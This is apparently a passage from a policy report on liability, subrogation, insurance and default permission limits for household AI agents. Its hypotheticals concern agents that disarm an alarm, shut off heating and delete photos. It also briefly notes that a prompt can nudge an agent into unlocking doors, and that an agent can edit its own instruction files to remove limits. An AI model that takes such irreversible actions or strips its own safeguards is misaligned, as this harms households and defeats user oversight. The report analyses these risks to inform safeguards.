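Home insurers often sue the makers of household equipment. In April 2026, Texas Farmers sued A.O. Smith over a flood that cost the insurer more than $172,000, blaming a faulty water heater (Romero, 2026, *Texas Farmers hits A.O. Smith with suit over alleged water heater defect*). State Farm wants more than $500,000 from Carrier Global for a furnace fire (Patti, 2025, *State Farm Says Furnace's Maker Must Pay For Fire Damage*).

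The closest case to one involving a household agent is Homesite's suit against Wyze Labs, a smart-home device maker. Homesite paid $691,305 for a house fire that it blamed on a robot vacuum cleaner, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurer files product liability suit after robo-vacuum allegedly ignites house* (2024). No outcome appears to be public. Insurers can lose these cases. In January 2025, a jury rejected all of State Farm's claims against Techtronic and Home Depot over a charger that State Farm blamed for a fire (Exlitem's *Jury Sides with Techtronic in State Farm Fire Lawsuit*).

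All of these losses are much larger than the one in ALARM, but insurers also pursue smaller sums. Insurance Journal (2015) reports that Citizens had eight employees working on recoveries in 2014, and that they brought in an average of more than $12,000 per claim. The insurer in ALARM paid close to that amount, though a plumber's bad pipe fitting is probably easier to prove than a defect in an AI agent.

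Nobody appears to publish the share of American homeowners' losses that insurers recover through subrogation. The closest figure comes from a survey of insurers' chief financial officers in PropertyCasualty360 (2009), which found an average recovery of 8.41% of paid losses across all types of insurance. Only 56% of the officers knew their company's figure. KPMG's *Property & Casualty Insights* (2014) explains that insurers recover little after natural disasters and that companies with many car policies recover more, so the rate for homes is probably below 8.41%. KPMG also notes that regulatory filings combine subrogation with salvage, the money insurers make by selling damaged property, so the filings don't show the subrogation rate separately.

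Insurers also overlook chances to recover what they have paid. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers are overlooking subrogation options when paying claims* (2021) gives an estimate that this happens in 15% of all claims and costs insurers $15 billion a year. These chances may be especially easy to miss in claims involving household agents, because an adjuster may not realise that an agent was involved.

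### Contract terms that bind the insurer

Any defence the developer has against the family, including a liability cap, an arbitration clause or the family's own fault, also works against the family's insurer. The insurer in ALARM could spend thousands of dollars proving that the agent was defective and then collect only $240.

Alarm companies have used such caps against insurers for years. After a fire in Pennsylvania, a federal court let Travelers continue its claim against ADT but limited any recovery to $500 (decision published by Justia). White and Williams' *Beware a Security Company's Contract May Eliminate Your Causes of Action* describes another contract with a limit of $199. In a case much like HEATING, a furnace failed and a pipe burst. The insurer alleged wilful misconduct by the alarm company, but the contract's limit still applied (SDM's *Limitation of Liability Prevails*).

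Many alarm contracts go further and include a waiver of subrogation, in which the customer gives up the insurer's right to sue. In January 2014, pipes burst in the Kernion family's home in Georgia while they were away. Allstate paid for the damage and sued ADT, alleging that ADT had wired a water sensor incorrectly. But the family had promised ADT that their insurance would waive any right of subrogation. They had also agreed, in wording quoted in Butler's *Pre-Loss Subrogation*, to "look solely to the proceeds of such insurance" for losses above ADT's cap.

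Allstate argued that the waiver was invalid because it was not prominent enough. In Georgia, a clause that excuses a company from liability must be prominent, but the court held that a waiver of subrogation is not such a clause and dismissed the suit (White and Williams' *In Georgia a Waiver of Subrogation Clause Is Not an Exculpatory Clause*).

A waiver can protect a company that was grossly negligent, which a cap often cannot do. In *Even Best Contracts May Not Be Ironclad*, Kirschenbaum describes another ADT case in which the court enforced a waiver despite an allegation of gross negligence. The court reasoned that the customer can still be compensated, because a waiver only requires the money to come from insurance. A court applying Maryland law used similar reasoning, according to SDM. This makes sense for the family, but it also lets the company be very careless at the insurer's expense.

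These clauses discourage insurers from suing at all. A subrogation lawyer told a writer for SecurityInfoWatch that his office often turns down cases against security companies with well-written contracts.

A waiver doesn't always work. In 2015 a federal court let an insurer pursue the security company Tyco despite one (Cozen O'Connor's *Federal Court Permits Subrogated Insurer to Seek Recovery from Tyco* (2015)). A company also needs to produce its contract. Great Northern sued ADT for $700,000 over frozen pipes, alleging that ADT had agreed to monitor the temperature and failed to warn anyone that it was low. ADT couldn't find the contract (Kirschenbaum's *Water Damage Suit Finds ADT Caught Without Contract* (2022)). An AI developer is unlikely to have this problem, since it publishes its terms online and records who accepted them.

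A developer could add a waiver of subrogation to its terms in a few lines, and the family would have little reason to object. The standard HO-3 home policy lets policyholders waive their rights against others in writing before a loss, so accepting the terms shouldn't endanger their cover. But if the family in ALARM waived its rights after the loss, by accepting a $240 refund "in full settlement" before its insurer had paid, that could destroy the insurer's claim and put the family's own $13,000 at risk.

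### Suing the family instead

An insurer generally can't use subrogation against its own policyholder. Otherwise, it could pay the family in HEATING $29,000 and then demand the money back because the instruction was careless. But the family's fault still reduces what the insurer can collect from the developer. In ALARM, the family and its insurer bear 20% of the loss, or $2,800, even if they win.

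The rule does not protect the family from the neighbour's insurer. Citizens once recovered $125,000 from a condominium owner's insurer because the owner had broken the building's rules by leaving the water on during a long absence (Insurance Journal, 2016). The neighbour's insurer in HEATING might prefer a similar claim, because it is easier to show that the family left for January without checking the heating than that an AI agent was defective. The family's liability insurer would then have to decide whether to seek a contribution from the developer.

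### Proving what the agent did

Subrogation lawyer Joseph Rich said in a webinar that insurers need to preserve evidence quickly and hire the right experts (Claims Journal, 2022). With an ordinary appliance, the evidence is often a physical object that is easy to store. When USAA sued Whirlpool over a flooded home, it could point to a fractured valve in the dishwasher (PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

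An agent leaves no broken part to inspect, so an insurer has to rely on records. Ian Stewart's article for CLM lists what a claimant would need after an accident with a home robot: decision logs, sensor data, the exact version of the AI model and experts who can interpret them. Stewart expects these cases to be expensive for both sides and to involve disputes over proprietary data. An agent that works only through software would raise the same problems. An adjuster in HEATING should therefore save the thermostat's history immediately and ask the developer in writing to keep its logs, before the developer deletes them or replaces the model.

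This work can cost more than a single claim is worth. Suppose the insurer in HEATING has a 50% chance of recovering its $29,000, which makes the claim worth $14,500 on average. If lawyers and experts cost $15,000, it should not sue. But if the insurer has 100 similar claims, it might pay $150,000 for one investigation of the agent and another $3,000 for work on each claim. The cost then falls to $4,500 per claim, and suing becomes worthwhile. These costs and chances are invented, but insurers do combine claims in this way.

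Claims Journal (2012) explains how insurers recover what they have paid out for damage caused by faulty products. Experts examine hundreds of failures together to confirm a common defect, lawyers file test cases, and smaller insurers can join larger ones. A speaker named Rectanus said Liberty Mutual's recoveries had exceeded its profit the year before, though that could partly reflect a poor year for profits.

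This approach could suit household agents unusually well, since thousands of homes may run the same software and receive the same faulty update. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A flaw in one model could therefore affect several developers' agents. The paper recommends a shared database of AI incidents and encourages insurers to require forensic reports before settling major claims. Its proposals mainly concern business insurance, and a $29,000 water claim may not count as major. Home insurers could start more cheaply by asking on every claim form whether an AI agent controlled the heating or alarm.

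Arbitration clauses make it harder to combine claims, but perhaps only slightly. OpenAI's rule for batching similar claims would also save money for an insurer with 50 nearly identical claims.

### What the European directive gives insurers

The European Union's new product liability directive compensates only human beings for their own losses, but Article 5(2)(a) also allows a claim by anyone who "was subrogated" to the injured person's right by law or contract. The insurer in HEATING can therefore claim for the family's wet floors as if it were the family.

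The insurer should be able to ask the court for the developer's logs under Article 9, which applies to any claimant who has made a plausible case. It should also be able to rely on the presumptions of defect in Article 10. These rules address the insurer's most expensive problem, which is proving the defect. In most European countries the loser also pays at least part of the winner's legal costs, whereas American litigants usually pay their own.

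Article 15 stops a developer from using its terms to limit its liability "in relation to the injured person". A developer might argue that this wording doesn't protect an insurer, because the insurer has already paid the family, so a waiver of subrogation would be valid. The insurer would reply that it is exercising the injured person's own right, and that recital 56 rules out all contractual exceptions. The insurer's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a developer could make Article 5(2)(a) useless with one line in its terms.

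The insurer still has to act in time. Article 16 gives claimants three years to sue from when the injured person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. An insurer that takes two years to notice a pattern in its claims may have only one year left to sue over the oldest ones.

A small developer might also avoid paying if the insurer sues the device maker instead. Article 12 lets a device maker that builds a small enterprise's software into its product agree not to seek repayment from that enterprise. If an alarm maker had signed such an agreement with a start-up that supplied its agent, the alarm maker would bear the loss itself. The insurer could still sue the start-up directly.

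### Who pays in the three cases

The table shows who bears the losses if every subrogation claim succeeds. It excludes legal costs, and the household and the insurer share any recovery in proportion to their losses. The American figures are for a case where the $240 cap is valid and subrogation has not been waived. The European figures are for a case where the new directive applies and stolen goods count as damage.

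The family bears 20% of the fault in ALARM. In HEATING it took reasonable care and bears none, so its policy covers the burst pipe. The neighbour has a separate home policy, also with a $1,000 deductible.

| Loss and stage | Household pays | Its insurer pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM, before subrogation | $1,000 | $13,000 | $0 |
| ALARM, after, United States | $983 | $12,777 | $240 |
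| ALARM, after, European Union | $200 | $2,600 | $11,200 |
| PHOTOS, before and after, both | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |
| HEATING, family's home, before | $1,000 | $29,000 | $0 |
| HEATING, family's home, after, United States | $992 | $28,768 | $240 |
| HEATING, family's home, after, European Union | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
| HEATING, neighbour's flat, before | $1,000 | $7,000 | $0 |
| HEATING, neighbour's flat, after, both | $0 | $0 | $8,000 |

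Subrogation does not apply in PHOTOS because the insurer paid nothing, so it has no claim to take over. The family itself would have to sue the developer. In Europe it could claim the full $2,500, but without an insurer's lawyers.

In the United States, the neighbour's insurer has the strongest claim against the developer because the neighbour never accepted the developer's terms, so no cap, waiver or arbitration clause binds the insurer. The developer could owe $8,000 for damage to the neighbour's flat below but only $240 for the $30,000 of damage in its customer's home.

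### Calculating the developer's share

The table assumes that insurers always sue and always win. To estimate what the developer would pay on average over many similar losses, multiply three numbers:

Developer's share = (chance that someone brings a claim) × (chance that it succeeds) × (fraction of the loss awarded)

A settlement counts as a success, and the amount paid counts as the award. Here are a low and a high estimate for ALARM:

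| | Low: United States, valid cap | High: European Union, new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim | 5% | 70% |
| Chance of success | 50% | 75% |
| Fraction awarded | 1.7% ($240 of $14,000) | 80% ($11,200 of $14,000) |
| Developer's share | 0.04% | 42% |
| Average payment per loss | $6 | $5,880 |

The chances that an insurer will bring a claim and win it are assumptions, because nobody has data on subrogation against the developers of household agents. The low estimate is for an insurer with little to gain because its claim is capped, and the high estimate is for one that has already found the same fault in many homes. The fractions awarded come from the invented facts and legal assumptions behind the table of losses.

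The developer's share depends on both the law and the insurer's willingness to sue. If the American insurer sued and won as often as the European one, the cap would still limit the developer's share to 0.9%, or $126. If the European insurer sued and won as rarely as the American one, the share would be only 2%, or $280, despite the better law. The high estimate would drop to 6%, or $840, if European courts decided that stolen goods don't count as damage.

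An American developer can bear a much larger share of the loss when the victim is not a customer. In HEATING, with a 70% chance of a claim and a 75% chance that it succeeds, the developer would pay an average of $4,200 for the neighbour's flat, or 53% of that loss.

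## When liability makes a developer take more care

A developer that expects to pay 42% of the loss in ALARM has more reason to prevent such burglaries than one that expects to pay 0.04%. But how careful the developer will be also depends on how much the precautions cost.

### The care formula

Suppose a developer could test every update against thousands of loosely worded household requests before releasing it. Per household, the tests cost c a year and reduce the expected yearly loss by d. The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The tests are worth doing if d is greater than c.

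The developer makes a different comparison, because it pays only part of the loss. If its share is s, the tests save it s × d. A developer that responds only to liability therefore runs them when:

s × d > c

If tests cost a developer $0.50 per customer and prevent $2 of losses per customer, a developer with a million customers would spend $500,000 to prevent $2 million of losses. If it had to pay for only 10% of those losses, the tests would save it $200,000 in compensation, so it would skip them. It will run the tests only if its share of the losses exceeds 25% ($0.50 divided by $2).

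The table applies this example to the rough estimates of the developer's share in ALARM and HEATING.

| Situation | Developer's share | What the tests save it per household | Does it run them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM, United States, valid cap | 0.04% | Less than $0.01 | No |
| ALARM, European Union, stolen goods don't count as damage | 6% | $0.12 | No |
| HEATING, United States, valid cap, neighbour below | 11% | $0.22 | No |
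| ALARM, European Union, stolen goods count | 42% | $0.84 | Yes |

The figure for HEATING combines average payments of $4,200 for the neighbour's flat and about $6 for the customer's home, out of a total loss of $38,000. The share would be close to zero in a detached house. An American developer with a valid cap therefore has more financial reason to protect customers who live above someone else.

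The formula leaves out the developer's legal bills. The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that these also encourage care. If defending a claim costs $3,000 and insurers sue over 5% of burglaries like ALARM, the average defence cost is $150 per loss. That is 25 times the $6 the American developer pays in compensation, but it raises the developer's effective share of the loss to only about 1.1%.

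The cost of testing per household also depends on how many customers the developer has. Economic models usually assume that the cost of care rises in proportion to sales, as it does when a carmaker fits a better brake to every car. But testing software costs roughly the same for any number of customers. A developer with 100,000 households would pay $5 per household for the same $500,000 of tests, which is more than the $2 per household that the tests save. Small developers could split the cost of a shared set of tests, and large ones have less excuse for skipping them.

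If injurers pay for only a small share of the harm they should pay for, courts could in principle make up for it by raising damages. Shavell explains that when the share is q, damages of 1/q times the harm restore the right incentive. If one family in 20 collected, the award in ALARM would have to be $280,000. American courts can award punitive damages, but usually only for conduct much worse than carelessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The European directive provides only for compensation.

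### Strict liability and negligence as incentives

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how the two rules affect the care people take and how much of a risky activity they engage in. Both rules can produce the right amount of care if courts work perfectly and the injurer pays for the whole harm, but they differ when the injurer pays for only part of it.

Suppose the tests cost the developer $0.50 per household a year and reduce a household's expected loss from $5 a year to $3. Under strict liability, the developer pays its share of the loss whether or not it runs the tests. Testing therefore saves it only its share of the $2 reduction, which exceeds the cost of the tests if that share is above 25%. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts consider the tests part of reasonable care, a developer that skips them can expect to pay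 its share of the full $5, so it will run them if that share is above 10%.

This advantage of negligence depends partly on courts being imprecise. A claimant has to prove that the carelessness caused the damage. If a court could tell exactly which accidents the tests would have prevented, a developer that skipped the tests would pay only for those accidents, and the threshold would return to 25%. With a language model, this will often be hard to tell, so the real threshold may lie somewhere in between.

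Strict liability works better than negligence for precautions that courts can't see. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Courts can't observe this, so they can't include it in the standard of care, but a driver who pays for every accident has a reason to do it anyway. Much of a developer's work is similarly hard to observe. An outsider may be able to confirm that the company ran 5,000 tests, but not whether its engineers thought hard about what to test.

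Negligence and strict liability also differ in who pays for accidents that happen even when everyone takes care. Shavell's example is a taxi company whose careful drivers still hit a few pedestrians. Under negligence the company owes nothing for these accidents, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability the fares include the cost of the accidents. For household agents, full strict liability would add the remaining $3 to the subscription, and a family that hardly benefits from letting software run its heating might decide not to subscribe.

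In practice, the law mixes strict liability and negligence, since the American test for a design defect resembles negligence. It is unclear what reasonable care means for an AI agent. Shavell shows that when courts might misjudge how careful people were, people may take more care than necessary. This could make developers too cautious where they face large awards. A developer whose liability is capped at $240 per customer would gain very little from this extra care.

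### Precautions by the family

A family that always received full compensation would have no financial reason to be careful. Comparative fault and contributory negligence avoid this problem, and Shavell shows that such a defence can make both sides take proper care. But he also proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can make both sides choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss to do so. In HEATING, the activities are the developer promoting its agent in cold places and the family leaving the agent in charge during long absences.

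Defenders of liability caps could argue that families take some precautions more carefully when they bear the losses, but a developer can sometimes prevent the same loss for less money. Suppose a backup drive costs $10 a year and an agent destroys a family's photos once in a thousand years, at a cost of $2,500. The drive prevents $2.50 of expected loss a year, so it isn't worth buying for this purpose alone, although it also protects against theft, fire and worn-out disks. If the developer could prevent the same loss for 50 cents a year by keeping deleted files for a month, it should do so.

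Insurance further weakens the argument for caps. In ALARM, the home insurer bears 93% of the loss before it recovers anything through subrogation. The cap therefore moves most of the incentive to prevent harm to a company that can't change the agent's code. Since the cap makes lawsuits pointless, the insurer could instead charge families less if they use a safer agent, but it would first have to find out which agents are safer.

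### Developers that cannot pay

A company can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes an injurer with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000. The injurer will treat the accident like one that costs $30,000, and so will take too little care. Lawyers call such defendants "judgment proof".

Suppose the faulty update that freezes pipes in 10,000 homes and does $380 million of damage has a 1% chance of happening each year, and $500,000 of testing would remove this risk. The tests would prevent an expected loss of $3.8 million, so they are well worth doing. But a start-up with $20 million in assets can lose only that much, even if the law makes it liable for all the damage. The tests are therefore worth only 1% of $20 million to it, or $200,000, so it skips them. It would need more than $50 million in assets for liability alone to make the tests worthwhile.

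Google and Amazon could pay the damages. Start-ups are less likely to be able to, and free software may have no company behind it to pay. A start-up's founders may also hope to become very rich, which gives them more to lose than the company's current assets, but that hope can encourage them to take risks as well as to be careful.

Companies that can't pay their liabilities in full also have less reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would protect the victims, by covering liability that the injurer could never have paid, and only 30% would protect the injurer itself.

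Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of money or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, finds drawbacks in both. A minimum can exclude small companies whose products do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance tends to make a company more careful if the insurer can observe how careful it is, but weakens its incentive to be careful if the insurer can't.

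Another solution is to make a richer company liable as well, if it has some control over the risk. Under the European directive, for example, an alarm maker that builds a start-up's agent into its product is also liable for that agent. The alarm maker then has a reason to check the start-up's software before accepting it.

### Buyers who know the risk and buyers who don't

If customers knew exactly how dangerous each agent was, developers might take care without any liability. Suppose a family is choosing between two agents whose developers pay no compensation for harm. The carelessly developed agent costs $240 a year, plus $5 in expected losses. The tested one costs $240.50, plus $3 in expected losses. A well-informed family chooses the tested agent because its total cost is $243.50 rather than $245, so the careless developer has to improve or lose its customers.

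Daughety and Reinganum (2010) show in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* that having no liability is better in this ideal market. Companies already take the right amount of care, so lawsuits would only add legal costs to the price.

When customers know only the average risk, a business can't earn more by being safer. Shavell imagines diners who know how often restaurants cause food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that cleaned more thoroughly couldn't charge more for it, so none would. Families choosing an agent are in a similar or worse position, because nobody publishes accident rates for individual agents.

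In 1977 the economist Michael Spence studied buyers who misjudge a product's risk. According to Daughety and Reinganum's summary, he found that a competitive market without liability fails to produce the right amount of care, whether buyers underestimate or overestimate the risk. Strict liability corrects this because the company pays for the losses whatever its customers believe.

The ideal market also depends on families bearing their own losses, but insured families mostly don't. In ALARM the deductible is one-fourteenth of the loss. If the two agents posed only this kind of risk, an insured family would expect to lose about $0.36 a year with the careless agent and $0.21 with the tested one. The tests would save the family an expected 15 cents but add 50 cents to the price. Even a perfectly informed family would choose the careless agent, unless its home insurer offered a discount for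 the tested one.

Strict liability can reduce sales too much if a few companies dominate the market. In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, Polinsky and Rogerson (1983) consider customers who buy too much of a product because they underestimate its risk. Companies with little competition charge high prices, which reduces sales and partly offsets this overbuying. Strict liability still produces the right level of safety, but it raises the price and corrects the overbuying, so sales end up too low. Negligence can then be the better rule. This may matter if Google and Amazon come to control most of the market for household agents, but both also use cheap or free agents to attract customers to their other products, which makes high prices less likely.

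### The dispute over whether product liability is worth its cost

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue for less liability, or none, for many widely sold products. Companies already lose sales when their products hurt people, safety regulations add further pressure, and insurance compensates many victims, so the extra benefit of lawsuits may be small. Meanwhile, victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive. They add that studies of several such products found no measurable improvement in safety from product liability.

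They make important exceptions. Liability is more useful for products that are not widely sold, because customers and regulators pay less attention to such products. It is also more useful when a company harms strangers, who aren't its customers and so can't punish it by shopping elsewhere.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), Goldberg and Zipursky reply that the evidence is far too thin to justify abolishing a whole body of law. They point out that accepting the argument would remove even ordinary negligence claims by injured customers, leaving them with fewer rights than they had in 1842, when an English court let only direct buyers sue over careless manufacturing. They find Polinsky and Shavell's trust in markets and regulators "inexplicable", and object that the pair ignore the basic principle that people whom a company wrongfully injures should be able to hold it to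 account.

Only half of the sceptical argument applies to household agents. Home insurance pays for many of the losses, as in ALARM, but it pays nothing in PHOTOS. Customers can't compare the safety of agents, and there appears to be no American safety regulation on how an agent should handle a burglar alarm or a thermostat in January. The neighbour in HEATING is a stranger to the developer, so Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning favours liability there.

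The point about legal costs is harder to answer. If it costs more than $14,000 in lawyers and experts to move $14,000 from a developer to a burgled family's insurer, the lawsuit is worthwhile only if it prevents other burglaries. One well-publicised case about a common fault could do that, but further suits over the same fault would probably add little.

### Evidence from other industries

The economist W. Kip Viscusi and his colleague Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their spending on research. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), Viscusi reports that moderate liability was associated with more research and more new products, while very high liability was associated with less of both. In their 1993 paper, they estimated that at the average level of liability, companies spent about 15% more on research relative to their sales. Viscusi warns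 that cause and effect are difficult to separate, and research spending is only a rough measure of safety.

Viscusi is much more critical of very large awards. By 2008, American juries had awarded punitive damages of at least $100 million in 100 cases, and the amounts varied so much that companies could hardly plan for them. He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who compared accidental deaths, excluding road accidents, across states between 1981 and 2000. They estimated that laws limiting liability had prevented a net 24,000 deaths. One possible reason is that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper. The study is weak evidence about household harms such as burst pipes, because few household agents save lives.

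Liability can affect companies further down a supply chain, as it did with medical implants. Around 1990, makers of jaw implants faced a wave of lawsuits, and patients also sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers responded by no longer selling to many implant makers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while patents in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not fall significantly. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from most such suits.

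The same could happen with household agents. A model maker that earns a few cents from each family might forbid developers to connect its model to alarms if it risked paying for every burglary. Developers could switch to a model they can download and run themselves, whereas implant makers could not easily replace specialised plastics. But the switch might leave families with a weaker model.

In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found an effect in the opposite direction. Inventors in states that limited doctors' liability filed fewer patents for medical devices, presumably because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less use for equipment that prevents mistakes. Similarly, a developer that pays almost nothing for accidents has little reason to buy better tests for household agents.

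None of these studies measured software or ordinary property damage, so they can't show what a household agent's developer would do. Software also differs in that a developer can fix every copy within a day, which makes many precautions cheap. If Moore and Viscusi's pattern holds for software at all, American developers whose liability is capped at a few hundred dollars are near the bottom of the range, where more liability should encourage research. A European developer that faced unlimited claims after one bad update might be nearer the top.

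### Whether the developer's insurer could reward safety

A developer can insure against its own liability, and the insurer might then act as a kind of private regulator. The danger is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes several ways insurers can counter it. They can inspect customers, require certain safety practices, charge careful companies less, leave part of each loss with the customer, or refuse claims that break the policy's terms. Some also pay for safety research.

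Insurers have sometimes made products and services much safer. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and it went on to test and certify electrical goods. Trout and colleagues also describe the Closed Claims Project, which used data from medical malpractice claims to improve medical practice. Deaths fell sharply, and insurance became easier to get.

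Insurers have also failed to improve safety. Trout mentions some that charged too little to win customers, and others that encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. He concludes that insurance has much more potential to improve safety for catastrophes that harm outsiders than for small risks or accidents that harm a product's own customers, which markets already give companies some reason to prevent. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents. His conclusion narrows the case for his employer's product, which counts in its favour.

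Insurance passes on the incentive that liability creates, but an insurer can't offer a discount larger than the amount it expects to save on claims. If the tests prevent $2 of loss per household and the developer is liable for 42% of it, the insurer saves $0.84 and can offer a discount that covers the tests' 50-cent cost. If a valid American liability cap cuts the developer's share to 0.04%, the insurer saves less than a tenth of a cent.

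Insurance can do more to encourage care when a developer would otherwise be judgment proof. Suppose the start-up with $20 million had to insure the full $380 million. An insurer that could check its work should charge it about $3.8 million a year if it skipped the tests and almost nothing for this risk if it ran them. The start-up would then be willing to spend $500,000 on the tests.

### AI exclusions and new AI policies

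Most businesses that want cover for injuries and property damage buy commercial general liability insurance. Few of these policies mentioned AI until recently. Trout and colleagues report that in a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents.

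Since January 2026, American insurers have had the option to add standard exclusions for generative AI to these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which also writes the HO-3 home form, drafted them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI, along with certain other harms such as defamation. CG 35 08 does the same for policies that cover only a company's products and completed work.

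The exclusions define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. A household agent built on a language model can write text, so the insurer would probably win even if the developer argued that turning off a thermostat creates no content. The developer in HEATING would then have to pay the neighbour's $8,000 itself. In PHOTOS, the developer would often have no cover even without an AI exclusion, because the standard general liability policy does not treat electronic data as tangible property.

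These exclusions may not make agents more dangerous. A rich developer without insurance pays its whole share of every loss, so it has a stronger reason to be careful than a developer whose insurer can't tell good software from bad. But a developer with little money may go bankrupt and leave the neighbour unpaid.

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than their sellers promised. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, for businesses whose AI tools make costly mistakes. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company assesses agents against its own safety standard and also offers insurance.

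A policy that pays when performance gets worse may not suit household agents well. An agent that has always confused notifications with burglar alarms hasn't got worse, so the developer in ALARM might receive nothing. These policies are also mainly for businesses. As of early December 2026, no insurer appears to have published a policy specifically for developers of household agents.

### Why agent losses are hard to price

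Insurers usually base prices on past claims, but there are hardly any for AI agents, and old data soon become misleading. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete without help doubles roughly every four months. They recommend that insurers test agents directly and use the scores when setting prices, much as cyber insurers can hire hackers to probe a company's defences.

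If every customer of an agent is charged the same price, some could pay far too much and others far too little. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated 25,000 tasks for business customers. A flat price for each product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for a price based on the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions. Under flat pricing, customers with little at risk overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

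These numbers come from invented customers and the researchers' own rules, so they show only how large the error could be. In an expert check, 295 of 300 loss estimates passed, which confirms only that the rules were reasonable. Xu and colleagues also studied 1,000 real records of agents writing software. Stepping in before risky actions reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, whereas accurate pricing alone would only have changed who paid.

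They conclude that nobody can insure a general-purpose agent as such. An insurer can price only a defined role, in which the agent has limited permissions and leaves comparable records. A household agent that runs the heating in a hundred thousand similar flats might qualify. One that also tidies laptops, answers email and pays bills would not, unless the insurer priced each job separately. The records would also contain much about a family's private life, so many families might refuse to share them for a small discount.

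Insuring more homes doesn't remove the risk of a faulty update. If pipes burst independently, an insurer with a million homes can predict its average loss quite accurately. But suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an update that adds $100 to the average loss per home. The expected cost is only $1 per home, but in a year with such an update the insurer owes an extra $100 million, or $1 billion if it insures ten million homes. So it has to hold a large reserve, buy insurance of its own or exclude such updates from the policy. An exclusion would leave a small developer uninsured against the accident most likely to bankrupt it.

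## Limiting an agent's authority by default

A developer can reduce accidents by testing its agent more or by giving it less authority to begin with. An agent that can't disarm an alarm without a person's consent won't cause the loss in ALARM, even if it misreads a request about notifications. This kind of limit can cost the developer less than testing because the developer doesn't have to predict how the misreading will happen.

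### Limits a developer can set

Most of the useful limits for a home are simple:

- Read-only access lets the agent look at files or accounts without changing them.
- A confirmation prompt makes the agent ask a person before it does something irreversible.
- Recoverable deletion moves files to a folder where they stay for a while, such as 30 days.
- A protected list names equipment that the agent may never operate without a person, such as alarms, locks and, in freezing weather, the heating.
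- Time and spending limits stop the agent after an hour or after $50, for example, until somebody renews its authority.

Home Assistant lets users choose which devices a voice assistant can control. Its page *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that this keeps people from accidentally operating sensitive devices, such as locks and garage doors. *Mesa-core*, a hobbyist's post on the Home Assistant forum, describes a program for finer control that sorts each action on each device into allowed, ask first or refused. The post warns that an agent without such a program will "happily unlock a door or disarm an alarm" if a prompt nudges it that way.

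A limit written only in the agent's instructions is weaker than one enforced by separate software that blocks forbidden commands. An OpenClaw agent can edit the files that contain its instructions, as Shapira and colleagues note, so it could delete the limit. In Claude Code, users can write "deny rules" that apply even in the mode that skips all approvals, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

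### What current products allow by default

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three settings for Claude Cowork. In Manual mode, Claude asks before it acts. In Auto mode, an automated check reviews most actions and blocks those it considers unsafe. In Skip mode, Claude generally acts without asking, and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic began making Auto the default in most of its consumer apps in late October 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

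Cowork still needs the user's permission to permanently delete a file. But this protection doesn't apply when Claude controls the mouse and keyboard (Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*). The company's browser agent is not allowed to make purchases or permanently delete anything in any mode (Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*).

Google tells users that Gemini can't unlock doors or perform security actions that need a PIN. However, Gemini will turn off a thermostat on request, and Google mentions no minimum temperature. Amazon lets Alexa disarm an alarm by voice only if the user has opted in and set a code. Amazon requires this for every security system that connects through its interface, including Ring's.

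ChatGPT users can choose among up to four levels of permission for connected apps, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". They can select the loosest level only for a particular app or account, not from the standard account-wide menu (OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*). On certain websites, ChatGPT's agent has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it (OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*).

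At the other extreme, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the user's machine without asking. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* calls this setting "YOLO mode" ("you only live once").

The table shows what three of these products would do if a family connected them to the relevant equipment or files and kept the default settings.

| Product | Disarm the alarm | Permanently delete photos | Turn off the heating |
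|---|---|---|---|
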